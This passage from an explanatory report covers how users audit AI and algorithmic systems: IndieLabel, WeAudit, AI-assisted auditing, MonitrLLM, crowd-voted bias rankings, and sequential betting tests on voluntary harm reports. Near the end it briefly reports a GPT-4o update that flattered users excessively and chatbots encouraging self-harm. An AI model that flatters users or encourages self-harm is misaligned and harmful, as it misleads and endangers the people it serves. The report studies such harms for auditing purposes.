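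In a 45-minute interview, two union organisers said that FairFare's figures had helped them decide what to ask for and had influenced the wording of the 2024 law. That interview is the only evidence for either claim. Calacci and colleagues warn that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise researchers they wanted to keep working with, and one of the researchers was also a part-time organiser for the union. The researchers can't trace any phrase in the law to their data. The organisers did find it useful to cite individual rides on which Uber had taken 80 per cent or more, while the averages made less of an impression. The data probably helped the union negotiate, but nobody can tell whether the law would have passed without the data.

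### Recording what happens in the browser

An earlier project collected records as people used a system, instead of asking for them afterwards. In 2020 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. It could also record how they had arrived at a video.

Mozilla published its findings in 2021. Its 37,380 volunteers had sent in 3,362 reports, so at most 9 per cent of the volunteers had reported anything. YouTube had recommended 71 per cent of the reported videos, but people may watch more recommended videos than ones they search for, so this figure doesn't show that recommendations are worse than searches. Mozilla also reported that people were 40 per cent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. That comparison requires a count of the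 videos they watched without complaint.

An extension can record a person's opinion along with what happened, which Uber's files can't. But it records nothing from before the person installs it, and it misses whatever they watch in the phone app.

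## How can many users' judgements of AI outputs be combined?

People often disagree when they judge an AI system's output, because whether a comment is hateful or a chatbot's advice is harmful depends partly on who reads it and what they will do with it. Uber's files, by contrast, listed what each passenger paid and what the driver received, so anyone with both numbers would calculate the same cut for Uber. Anyone who combines many people's judgements of AI outputs has to decide how to treat the disagreement.

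Judgements of generative AI, which produces new text or pictures on request, are harder to combine because users can type almost anything. The Instacart volunteers could all put the same 20 items in their carts, but a chatbot has no fixed list of inputs. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word strings. Even if only one in a billion made sense, testers could try only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. A chatbot's measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on which inputs the testers choose.

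### Predicting one user's opinion of thousands of comments

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) began with an easier case, a program that rates existing comments. Its tool, IndieLabel, lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. The New York Times, El País and other publishers were using Perspective at the time, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022). Publishers can use Perspective's scores to send comments to a human moderator or reject them automatically.

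A user who wanted to know where she disagreed with Perspective would normally have to rate thousands of comments. IndieLabel shortens the work to about half an hour:

1. She rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They cover the whole range, with extra examples near the line between toxic and acceptable.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model on her ratings and predicts how she would rate thousands of other comments.
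3. She picks a topic from a menu or types in a list of words. A chart then shows where Perspective's scores on that topic match her predicted ratings and where they don't.
4. She reads some of the comments, selects examples of a problem, explains what is wrong and produces a report for the developers.

The predictions rely on collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. Perspective's training data records how individual people rated comments. If the people who agree with the user about the first 20 comments she rated mostly found another comment toxic, the model predicts that she would too.

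Seventeen people without technical backgrounds tried the tool separately and found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits. Experts already knew, for example, that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned race or gender identity, as Lam, Pan and colleagues explain in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. The users also raised problems that had received less attention. Perspective missed veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

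The users didn't always agree on the right answer. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer was insulting somebody, while others didn't want the word in their community at all. Averaging the two views would give the developers a middling toxicity score that neither side wanted. Stanford HAI quotes Michelle Lam, who led the work, as saying that "it's important to tease out these differences", so that developers know about them and decide openly which view to follow.

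The main risk is that somebody will mistake the predicted ratings for real ones. If the model extends 20 ratings to 5,000 comments, the user has supplied only 0.4 per cent of them herself. Suppose she would really disagree with Perspective about 10 per cent of the comments, and the model predicts her opinion (toxic or not) correctly 80 per cent of the time. The chart would then show two kinds of disagreement:

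real disagreements that the model predicts correctly: 10% × 80% = 8%

agreements that the model gets wrong: 90% × 20% = 18%

The user would appear to disagree with Perspective about 26 per cent of the comments, and more than two-thirds of those disagreements would be false. The errors might also be worst for the people whose opinions matter most to the audit. If hardly anyone in the training data shares a user's background, the model has to predict her opinions from those of people whose opinions differ from hers.

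The chart is therefore a good guide to where to look, but the comments the user has read and judged herself are much better evidence. To report how often she disagreed with Perspective on a topic, she would need to rate a random sample of comments on that topic without seeing the predictions.

### Checking a finding with other people

IndieLabel needs a ready-made collection of comments, but users who audit a program that turns text into pictures have to think of the requests themselves. WeAudit, a system for this kind of audit, divides the work into six activities. A user explores by trying different requests, inspects the pictures, reflects on whether they could harm anyone and reports what she has found. Other people then help discuss and verify the findings. Users can return to earlier activities, for example by trying new requests after a discussion.

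Imagine Maya asks for "a person cleaning an office" and gets four pictures of brown-skinned women. In the discussion, another user says he got two men. A third, who used to work as a cleaner, is more bothered that everyone in the pictures looks miserable. Maya now has a possible counterexample and a complaint that hadn't occurred to her.

To verify Maya's finding, other people need to check whether the program keeps producing such pictures and whether people think they are harmful. If 90 of 100 new pictures show brown-skinned women, the pattern is real even if half of the people checking see nothing wrong with it. If only 20 of the pictures do, Maya was probably unlucky with her first four, however strongly everyone objects to them. A shared report should give the two answers separately. It is also better for the people checking to see the pictures before they read Maya's complaint, which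 might influence what they notice.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a several-week field study, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and AI practitioners considered the reports useful enough to act on. Some of the paper's authors had also worked on WeAudit.

### What happened when AI helped the auditors

Park and colleagues then tried giving each auditor three AI assistants, in a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration that they presented in September 2026. One assistant suggests tests. Another reads the finished conversation, flags a possible failure, and gives it a category and a severity level. The third drafts the report. The human auditor chooses what to test, reads the replies and makes the final decision on what counts as a failure. A fourth program groups the finished reports for the staff responsible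 for the audited system. The workflow keeps the first four of WeAudit's activities but has no step in which other users discuss or verify a finding.

The researchers asked 71 students from one US university course to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the AI's help and 12 minutes without it. About half had help first, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference between the two conditions.

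The average student's success rate rose from 4.0 per cent without help to 14.2 per cent with it. Across all tests, 11 of 248 succeeded without help and 51 of 310 with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way.

The shopping assistant was the same in both conditions, so neither figure is its true failure rate. Students decided for themselves whether a test had succeeded, so the rise may mean that the AI helped them write better tests, or that it made them readier to call an answer a failure. They rated 43 per cent of their exchanges as high or critical in severity when they had help and 14 per cent when they didn't. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which students had help.

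Students often kept what the AI had written. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, and in 96 per cent of these the student recorded the same category of failure. Students submitted unchanged 150 of the 160 reports the AI had drafted. One student admitted that, with the AI's help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Yet the students can't have accepted the AI's opinion on everything. They counted only 51 tests as successes, so they recorded no success for at least 224 of the 275 flagged exchanges. The AI may have flagged any sort of failure, while a success meant producing the failure the student was looking for. Either way, many of the categories in the students' reports probably came from the same program, so the 264 matching categories could all reflect that program's opinion rather than independent human judgements.

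The AI's suggestions also affected what the students tested. With help, the average student tried 3.3 types of test instead of 2.5. The students as a group had already covered every type without help, but with help the median number of students who tried each type rose from 10 to 21.5. Such repetition makes a finding more reliable if the tests are independent, but these tests often came from the same AI. Six students said that the suggestions had constrained their thinking, and one had begun to write their own tests in a similar style.

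Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for e-commerce. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered as well as how many failures it had found. The system's dashboard helps by showing successful tests alongside unsuccessful ones, and it shows both opinions when the auditor and the AI disagree.

The practitioners also wanted to rerun tests that had exposed a failure, to check whether a fix had worked. They would need the whole conversation, the auditor's reason for calling it a failure, and a record of which versions of the shopping assistant and the auditing programs were running. Without the version records, a failure might seem fixed only because somebody had changed the program that flags it.

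The four people disagreed about which failures to deal with first. One looked at severity before frequency, another would have raised privacy and fairness problems however rare they were, and a third started with the most common type of failure. Four people can't represent the industry, but their answers show why a single overall score would have been little use even to them.

### Grouping reports by theme and community

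Another way to combine judgements is to sort them by what went wrong. *MonitrLLM* describes a two-week trial in which 26 students at one US university used a browser extension to report on their ChatGPT conversations. Each report included the student's purpose, an account of how the conversation went, a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 and a link to the full conversation. The researchers could still open the conversations linked in 194 of the 206 reports.

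Two researchers read every conversation alongside the student's comments and sorted the failures into types. They counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that the conversation hadn't achieved its purpose.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Student dissatisfied, cause unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
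| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error or invented detail | 7 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT refused or lacked the ability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Sources missing or inadequate | 1 | 4.00 |
| All failures | 45 | 3.02 |
| No failure observed | 149 | 4.54 |

The average rating across all the conversations was high, at 4.19 out of 5, even though 23 per cent of them had failed. Conversations with factual errors were rated higher than those with misunderstandings, so a developer who ranked problems by rating would treat factual errors as less serious. But students can mark an answer down only for the errors they notice, so the higher rating may mean that they missed some. One student gave a conversation 4 out of 5 after 16 follow-up messages, while noting that about 10 per cent of what ChatGPT had said was inaccurate.

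Reading the ratings alongside the conversations also helped the researchers interpret long conversations. Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for those without. People presumably ask again when the first answer is bad, so the follow-ups may not have caused the failures. But a company that took long conversations as a sign of satisfied, engaged users would often be wrong.

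Sorting conversations into themes quickly produces small groups. For example, 30 of 100 academic conversations failed, compared with 13 of 60 about everyday matters. With so few conversations, chance could easily explain that gap. The students also reported only the conversations they thought worth reflecting on, so the 23 per cent failure rate doesn't describe everything they asked ChatGPT. Estimating reliable rates from voluntary reports requires further statistical methods.

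*MonitrLLM*'s other principle is to combine reports within one community and judge the system by that community's own purposes. If 20 court interpreters ran the same project and found failures in 30 of 50 conversations, pooling their reports with the students' would give a failure rate of 31 per cent. That is far above the students' rate and about half the interpreters'. Keeping each community's reports separate avoids this, but one group's results may not apply to another.

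The pilot only partly followed this principle. Students decided whether a conversation had succeeded, but the researchers wrote the form and chose the categories. They suggest that future communities help decide what to measure before anyone collects data. The interpreters might want a separate category for mistranslated legal terms, which the students' form would have grouped with other factual errors.

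### Putting possible biases to a vote

People can rank hundreds of findings by voting, without first agreeing on categories. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vote in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* to decide which possible biases in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for people) most deserved further review.

To find the biases, the researchers had the language model GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters in each group. For each character, the model chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation, such as ordering lunch or caring for a feverish child. The researchers kept a case if the groups' choices differed by more than chance would normally explain. They tried 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender identity or politics, and ended up with 506 cases.

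The researchers were deliberately searching for differences, so the 63 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the model is biased in everyday decisions. If a situation showed no difference, they could generate a new version up to three times. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, repeated up to four times, would flag as many as 19 per cent of the combinations, or about 150 of the 804, even if the model had no biases. Most of the 506 cases are probably genuine, though, since the groups' choices followed much the same order in over 90 per cent of the cases that the researchers repeated on two other models.

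Five hundred US adults compared 306 of the cases, two at a time, and chose which of each pair deserved priority for a review. They made 8,010 choices, so each case appeared about 52 times.

Individual choices were close to random. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. If a share q of people prefer one case in a pair, two people will agree with probability:

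q² + (1 − q)²

A result of 52.9 per cent corresponds to a typical split of about 62 to 38. One person's choice is weak evidence of such a preference, but many choices together can reveal it. Alexander and colleagues combined them with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a score. If two cases have scores a and b, the chance that a participant picks the first is:

eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A case that scores 0.5 higher than another has a 62 per cent chance of being chosen over it. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best match all the choices. In the results, 36 cases were clearly above average and 34 clearly below. Randomly shuffled choices would produce about 17 such cases, so the participants did have some shared priorities. The other 236 cases, more than three-quarters of the total, were too close to average to separate, so their exact ranks mean very little.

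Participants gave higher priority to cases where the stakes were higher or where every character in a group made the same choice. The size of the gap between groups affected priority only for political views. Voting can therefore reveal concerns that a simple measure of disparity would miss.

It can also conceal why people voted as they did. Some participants explained their choices, and they interpreted 31 cases in opposite ways. In one, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem frightened of everybody, while another thought it was what a woman would do. The case ranked 29th of 306, but a developer who saw only its rank wouldn't know about this disagreement.

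Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall. One case, in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th. Several participants found such behaviour believable and so saw less reason to investigate it. This is a serious weakness in a vote about stereotypes, because voters may be least likely to question the most familiar ones. The vote also forced people to choose between cases, so a low rank doesn't mean a case is harmless.

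A strong objection from a minority can disappear from the ranking altogether. Suppose that 10 per cent of voters belong to the group a case portrays and always choose it, while everyone else chooses it 45 per cent of the time:

10% + (90% × 45%) = 50.5%

The case would look like one nobody felt strongly about. Separate rankings for each group of voters would reveal the difference, but only if each group had enough voters. If a group made up 5 per cent of the 500 participants, its 25 members would have made about 400 choices, and each of the 306 cases would have appeared in only two or three of them. An auditor would have to deliberately recruit many more people from that group. Alexander and colleagues recommend including the communities that the cases portray, and keeping people's conflicting interpretations alongside the ranking.

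## How can voluntary reports become statistical evidence?

The students in the *MonitrLLM* trial chose which conversations to report, so their reports couldn't show how often ChatGPT failed them. Dai, Gradu and colleagues developed a way to use voluntary reports without knowing how often a system fails. They check whether one group sends in more than its share of the reports, then work out how much of the excess could come from that group being more willing to report.

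### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Suppose a consumer organisation sets up a website where people can report that Joan's bank wrongly refused them a loan. Women over 50 make up 10 per cent of the bank's applicants but send in 21 per cent of the reports. Their over-representation, which Dai and colleagues call β, is 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1.

Bayes' rule, which relates a probability to its reverse, shows what this number means:

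P(group | report) = P(report | group) × P(group) ÷ P(report)

The left-hand side is the group's share of the reports, and P(group) is its share of the applicants. Dividing both sides by P(group) gives:

β = P(group | report) ÷ P(group) = P(report | group) ÷ P(report)

So women over 50 file reports at 2.1 times the average rate. The software may harm them more often, or they may file more reports for each harm, or both. The two possibilities multiply:

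β = relative risk × (the group's reports per harm ÷ the average reports per harm)

If the organisation is willing to assume that the ratio in brackets is no higher than some number b, it can put a lower limit on the relative risk:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

With b = 1.5, the relative risk for women over 50 is at least 2.1 ÷ 1.5 = 1.4.

The same result follows from counting people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the software wrongly refuses 600 of them, and the website receives 200 reports, or one for every three wrongful refusals. Of these reports, 42 come from the 1,000 women over 50. If these women file 1.5 times as many reports per wrongful refusal as the average, they file one for every two, so their 42 reports correspond to 84 wrongful refusals. That is 8.4 per cent of the women, compared with 6 per cent of all applicants, so their relative risk is 8.4 ÷ 6 = 1.4. If the women report at a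 lower rate, the 42 reports correspond to more refusals and the relative risk is higher. The organisation doesn't need to know how many wrongful refusals there were in total, because doubling the number would double both percentages and leave their ratio the same.

Interpreting the reports requires b, the number of reports a group files per harm relative to the average for all applicants, and b can't be estimated from the reports alone. If women over 50 make up 10 per cent of applicants and their b is 2.1, they will file 21 per cent of the reports even if their risk of harm is no greater than average.

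### Checking after every report

The organisation also has to allow for chance. With 42 reports out of 200, the group's long-run share of reports could plausibly be from 16 to 27 per cent. At 16 per cent, the lower limit on the relative risk falls from 1.4 to about 1.1.

An ordinary significance test can account for chance if the organisation runs it once, after a number of reports fixed in advance. But staff will want to test the results as reports come in, and each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a standard two-sided test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when run once, the chance of at least one rises to about 19 per cent over ten evenly spaced tests and about 37 per cent over a hundred.

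Waiting for the planned number of reports would avoid this, but the bank might keep harming people in the meantime. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends sequential tests for this reason. They let an auditor monitor data continually and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit. That paper's test compares average outcomes between groups. Dai and colleagues adapted the idea to reports by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the population.

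### How the betting test works

An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets, report by report, that women over 50 send in more than a certain share of the reports. The organisation chooses this share by setting β. If β is 1.5, the share is 15 per cent. When the true share is 15 per cent or less, her bets are at best fair, and a theorem called Ville's inequality shows that her chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays.

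The test records the natural logarithm of the gambler's money, ω, which starts at 0. After each report:

new ω = old ω + ln(1 + λ × (x − βμ))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is the group's share of the population, so βμ is 0.15. The program sets the stake λ, which lies between 0 and 1, before processing the report. The stake starts at 0, and a formula raises it after a report from the group and lowers it after any other, generally in smaller steps as reports accumulate.

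Since the stake starts at 0, the first report only affects the next stake. Suppose it comes from a woman over 50, which raises the stake to its maximum of 1. The next report comes from a man:

ω = 0 + ln(1 + 1 × (0 − 0.15)) = −0.163

The formula lowers the stake to 0.777, and then another woman over 50 reports:

ω = −0.163 + ln(1 + 0.777 × (1 − 0.15)) = 0.344

The gambler's £1 has fallen to 85p and risen to £1.41.

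The organisation would probably monitor other groups too, with a separate bet on each. If it tests 20 groups and allows each a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will probably flag some group wrongly. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate, α, by the number of groups. Each of the 20 bets then has a limit of 0.25 per cent, so the gambler has to reach £400 before the test flags a group:

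threshold = ln(number of groups ÷ α) = ln(20 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 5.99

Monitoring 20 groups instead of one raises the gambler's target from £20 to £400, but it only about doubles the number of reports she needs, because a winning gambler's money grows exponentially. If the true share is 21 per cent and she always uses the best stake, she needs about 230 reports to reach £20 and about 470 to reach £400.

The choice of β matters far more. At β = 2, the gambler bets on a share above 20 per cent, and detecting the same true share of 21 per cent takes about 19,000 reports. At β = 2.1, the test will probably never flag the group, because its share isn't above 21 per cent. The lower limit of 1.4 in the worked example therefore assumes that the organisation knows the share is exactly 21 per cent. With b = 1.5, a flag at β = 1.5 shows only that the women's risk is above average. Dai and colleagues suggest starting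 with a low β and then testing the same reports at higher values, which is mathematically valid.

They compared the betting test with two simpler ones, which flag a group when its number of reports exceeds the expected number by a large enough margin. The exact Z-test uses a margin wide enough to guarantee the false-alarm limit from the first report onward. The approximate Z-test uses a narrower margin and flags groups sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate and holds only after many reports have arrived.

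### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on real reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They applied the tests to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set a false-alarm limit of 10 per cent for all the groups together.

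At β = 2, all three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 before any other group. The approximate Z-test did so after 34 reports, the betting test after 61 and the exact Z-test after 69, all between 22 February and 28 March 2021. At β = 3, the tests needed 70 to 111 reports. At β = 2, they then flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, after 241 to 530 reports. US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until that month.

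The tests identified young men as the group at greatest risk, which later studies confirmed. The tests might also have identified this group sooner. But the researchers already knew which condition to look for, whereas in early 2021 somebody would have had to choose it from all the symptoms in the database. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' published accounts of individual cases could have prompted that choice.

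It is also worth asking what a flag at β = 2 proves here. For the vaccine data the researchers used a second version of their argument, which concerns a group's actual rate of harm and doesn't compare it with the average:

rate of harm ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

In this formula, t is how often harmed members of the group report, and f is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the whole population's reporting rate. The researchers assumed that f was at most 2. If f is 2, the numerator is zero at β = 2, so a flag shows only that some of the group's reports are genuine. Estimating the rate of harm also requires t. In the bank example, half of the harmed women over 50 report, compared with 2 per cent of all applicants, so t is 25. If nobody reports falsely, the rate of harm is 2.1 ÷ 25 = 8.4 per cent, as before, but if t were 10, the same reports would imply 21 per cent.

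The test also does not separate harm the vaccine caused from illness that would have occurred anyway. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so we would expect some over-representation. Existing vaccine monitoring usually compares reports with how often the condition normally occurs. A flag from this test is a good reason to make that comparison for the flagged group.

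### Simulated reports from mortgage applicants

The mortgage experiment was harder because the groups and disparities were smaller and many reports didn't describe the harm in question. In 2021, the news organisation The Markup found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took The Markup's data for three of the largest lenders, about 183,000 applicants, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning that debt payments took up a manageable part of their income.

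No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, financially healthy applicants reported 90 per cent of their refusals and struggling ones only 10 per cent. In the second, every refused applicant filed a report. The third reversed the first, so struggling applicants reported most. The researchers ran each combination in 100 random orders. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm and, in brackets, the average true relative risk of the group flagged.

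| β | Who reports | Approximate Z-test | Exact Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Mostly healthy | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
| 1.2 | Everyone refused | 69 (1.59) | 1,546 (1.60) | 519 (1.65) |
| 1.2 | Mostly struggling | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | Mostly healthy | 316 (1.69) | 4,306 (1.73) | 1,542 (1.77) |
| 1.4 | Everyone refused | 163 (1.62) | 3,214 (1.72) | 1,073 (1.72) |
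| 1.4 | Mostly struggling | 95 (1.47) | 2,215 (1.66) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | Mostly healthy | 886 (1.68) | 11,755 (1.73) | 4,157 (1.82) |
| 1.6 | Everyone refused | 586 (1.69) | 7,410 (1.72) | 2,714 (1.75) |
| 1.6 | Mostly struggling | 271 (1.05) | 4,668 (1.72) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | Mostly healthy | 4,959 (1.74) | No alarm | 16,425 (1.98) |
| 1.8 | Everyone refused | 2,703 (1.72) | 29,751 (1.73) | 9,977 (1.89) |
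| 1.8 | Mostly struggling | 935 (1.58) | 14,072 (1.73) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Each run stopped at 40,000 reports. At β = 1.8, the exact Z-test never raised an alarm when the reports came mostly from healthy applicants, and it failed to raise one in 24 of the 100 runs when everyone reported. The betting test failed to raise an alarm in one run.

The tests were meant to find groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2, and the groups they flagged averaged at least that in nearly every case. The exception was the approximate Z-test at β = 1.6 when mostly struggling applicants reported. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else, and an investigator who relied on the result would have accused the lenders of harming the wrong people.

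Misleading reports can't fully explain the low figure, because the betting test used the same kind of reports and, after 1,688 of them, flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.71. The approximate test is also unreliable for very small groups. Under its formula, two of the first 60 reports are enough to flag a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of applicants, the smallest size the researchers kept. This may have contributed to the low figure, which Dai and colleagues don't explain and which looks odd compared with the same test's results at β = 1.4 and β = 1.8.

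The betting test seems the best choice of the three because its guarantee holds at any number of reports and it was always faster than the exact Z-test. It still needs a lot of reports: 519 on average at β = 1.2 with everyone reporting. If only one refused applicant in 100 reported, and the reporters were otherwise typical, the test would need about 52,000 refusals at β = 1.2 and nearly a million at β = 1.8.

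Even a correct flag wouldn't prove that a lender had discriminated. For example, the lender might have refused some of these applicants because they had poor credit histories, despite their healthy debt-to-income ratios.

### When the assumptions fail

The method needs each group's share of the affected population. US mortgage lenders must publish data on their applicants, but few operators of AI systems publish anything comparable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on deployment and use either don't exist or aren't public. A small error in the share can invalidate a finding. If women over 50 were really 14 per cent of the bank's applicants, their 21 per cent of the reports would give β = 1.5, and with b = 1.5 there would be no evidence of extra risk.

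For a chatbot, the number of users may be the wrong denominator. Somebody who talks to it for three hours a day has more chances to be harmed than somebody who asks it for a recipe once a month. A group of heavy users could therefore send in more reports per person than other groups, even if every conversation carried the same risk.

When nobody knows the denominator, Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing two periods. If the same fraction of harms comes to light in both periods, under-reporting cancels out of the trend. The analyst still needs to know whether use grew faster than harm. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

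Reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, show how hard even a comparison over time can be. A search of a public database of AI incidents found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries covered many conversations, so the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The increase is sixfold if we count entries and at least 5,000-fold if we count conversations. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

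The tests also treat each report as an independent draw from the same pool. Suppose a television programme for older women mentions the consumer organisation's website, and for a week women over 50 send in 40 per cent of the reports. At a stake of 0.5, about 60 such reports would flag the group, even though the bank's software hadn't changed. Copied and coordinated reports cause the same problem. Dai and colleagues note that other sequential tests could relax the independence assumption, and a later workshop abstract by Dai and colleagues describes unfinished work on drawing conclusions from reports that aren't independent.

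The limit b is the hardest assumption to defend. It depends on both how willing people are to complain and how many reports describe something other than the harm. In the simulation where everyone who was refused a mortgage filed a report, one group filed 2.3 times as many reports per harm as the average, even though people in every group behaved identically.

Suppose two groups each have 100 refusals, all reported, and a refusal counts as a harm if the applicant had healthy finances. In one group, 50 of the refused applicants did, so there are two reports for each harm. In the other, only 20 did, so there are five. An organisation that assumed b = 1.5 because both groups report refusals at the same rate would be wrong. It could reduce this problem by asking people for their income and debts and discarding reports that don't meet its definition of harm.

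### Measuring who reports

People also differ in how willing they are to complain, and researchers have studied this most thoroughly in cities. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared heating and hot water complaints from New York buildings in similar physical condition, made to 311, the city's service for requests and complaints. About 19 per cent of the buildings had clearly more or fewer complaints than their condition would suggest. Income, education, household type and language were all related to these differences.

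That approach requires a separate estimate of how many problems each building has. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) avoid this requirement in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*. If a district sends in 50 reports of fallen trees, it may have 50 fallen trees and very attentive residents, or 500 that people mostly ignore. Duplicate reports of the same tree let the city tell these cases apart, and Liu and colleagues prove that the remaining reports aren't enough without them.

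The first report of a tree shows that the tree has fallen. Any further reports, up to the time an inspector arrives, show how often people report a tree that is certainly there:

reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time between first report and inspection

Suppose inspectors always arrive ten days after the first report of a fallen tree. In one district, 100 fallen trees draw 200 further reports over a combined 1,000 days of waiting, a rate of 0.2 per tree per day. In another, 100 trees draw 50, a rate of 0.05. If people report at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is 1 divided by that rate, so a fallen tree goes unreported for an average of five days in the first district and 20 in the second. The calculation leaves out first reports because the city knows only about trees that have at least one.

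Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, accounting for the type and severity of each problem. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree would first be reported after an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For a less urgent root or pavement problem, the averages were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reporting rates were higher in areas with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents. Reporting rates also differed widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, but some of the links with residents' characteristics were different there.

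Tropical Storm Isaias provided a check on the method because it hit New York on 4 August 2020, so the researchers knew roughly when the trees had come down. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted reporting delay and found a strong correlation (0.88) between the groups' average predicted and actual delays. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore good at comparing neighbourhoods and types of incident, but poor at predicting when somebody will report a particular tree.

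Liu and colleagues think the method could also work for software bugs. Some AI failures resemble a fallen tree in that many people encounter the same one, as with the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning. With the reports and some information about who sent them, researchers could have compared how readily different kinds of user reported that bug. They would have needed to recognise that "it keeps forgetting things" and "it repeats itself" described the same fault, and to exclude reports from people who were only repeating what they had read.

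Joan's refusal is different because nobody else can come across it. Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't easily handle private incidents, and most decisions about individuals are private. Reporting rates for public faults wouldn't be a safe substitute, because someone who readily reports a software bug may be reluctant to tell a stranger about a failed loan application.

For private harms, an investigator would have to check a sample of cases, which Dai, Raji and colleagues list as one way to learn about reporting behaviour. Urban researchers have done something similar. According to *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a model by Agostini, Pierson and Garg combines residents' plentiful but biased reports with a small number of unbiased government inspections.

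At Joan's bank, a regulator's random sample of 500 qualified applications found 30 wrongful refusals, 20 of women and 10 of men. The regulator could ask those 30 people whether they had filed a report. If eight of the women and two of the men had, women would seem to report twice as readily as men, though with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The sample already gives a direct estimate of the gap in wrongful refusals between women and men. A larger sample would also provide a defensible b, which the consumer organisation could use to interpret new reports until the next inspection.

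### Harms that nobody listed

All of these tests require someone to define the harm in advance, so they cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought of. The evidence they need grows fairly slowly as more harms are defined. If the vaccine researchers had monitored 100 symptoms in all 29 groups, the betting test would have needed somewhat less than twice the evidence, because its threshold would have risen from ln(290) = 5.7 to ln(29,000) = 10.3.

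In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (June 2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues presented a monitoring method that doesn't need such a list. They collected 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. A program learns which topics and styles recur in the posts, and a language model describes each one in words. Two kinds of sequential test run as new posts arrive. One raises an alarm when the learned topics no longer describe the posts well, and the program then learns a new set. The other raises an alarm when a chosen topic becomes much more common than before. Analysts can add or drop topics during monitoring if they divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests.

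The researchers ran this method on the old posts as if they were new. It detected a rise in emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024. The rise had begun soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model that May. The model's behaviour was not widely discussed in public until April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made it flatter users excessively.

This method compares a topic with its own past, so it doesn't require data on how many people use ChatGPT or what share of them post. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population, but that difference can't create a trend if it stays the same. A trend can, however, come from a change in what people think is worth posting. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, which Dai, Garcia and colleagues attribute partly to programmers getting used to the tool or moving to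 specialist forums.

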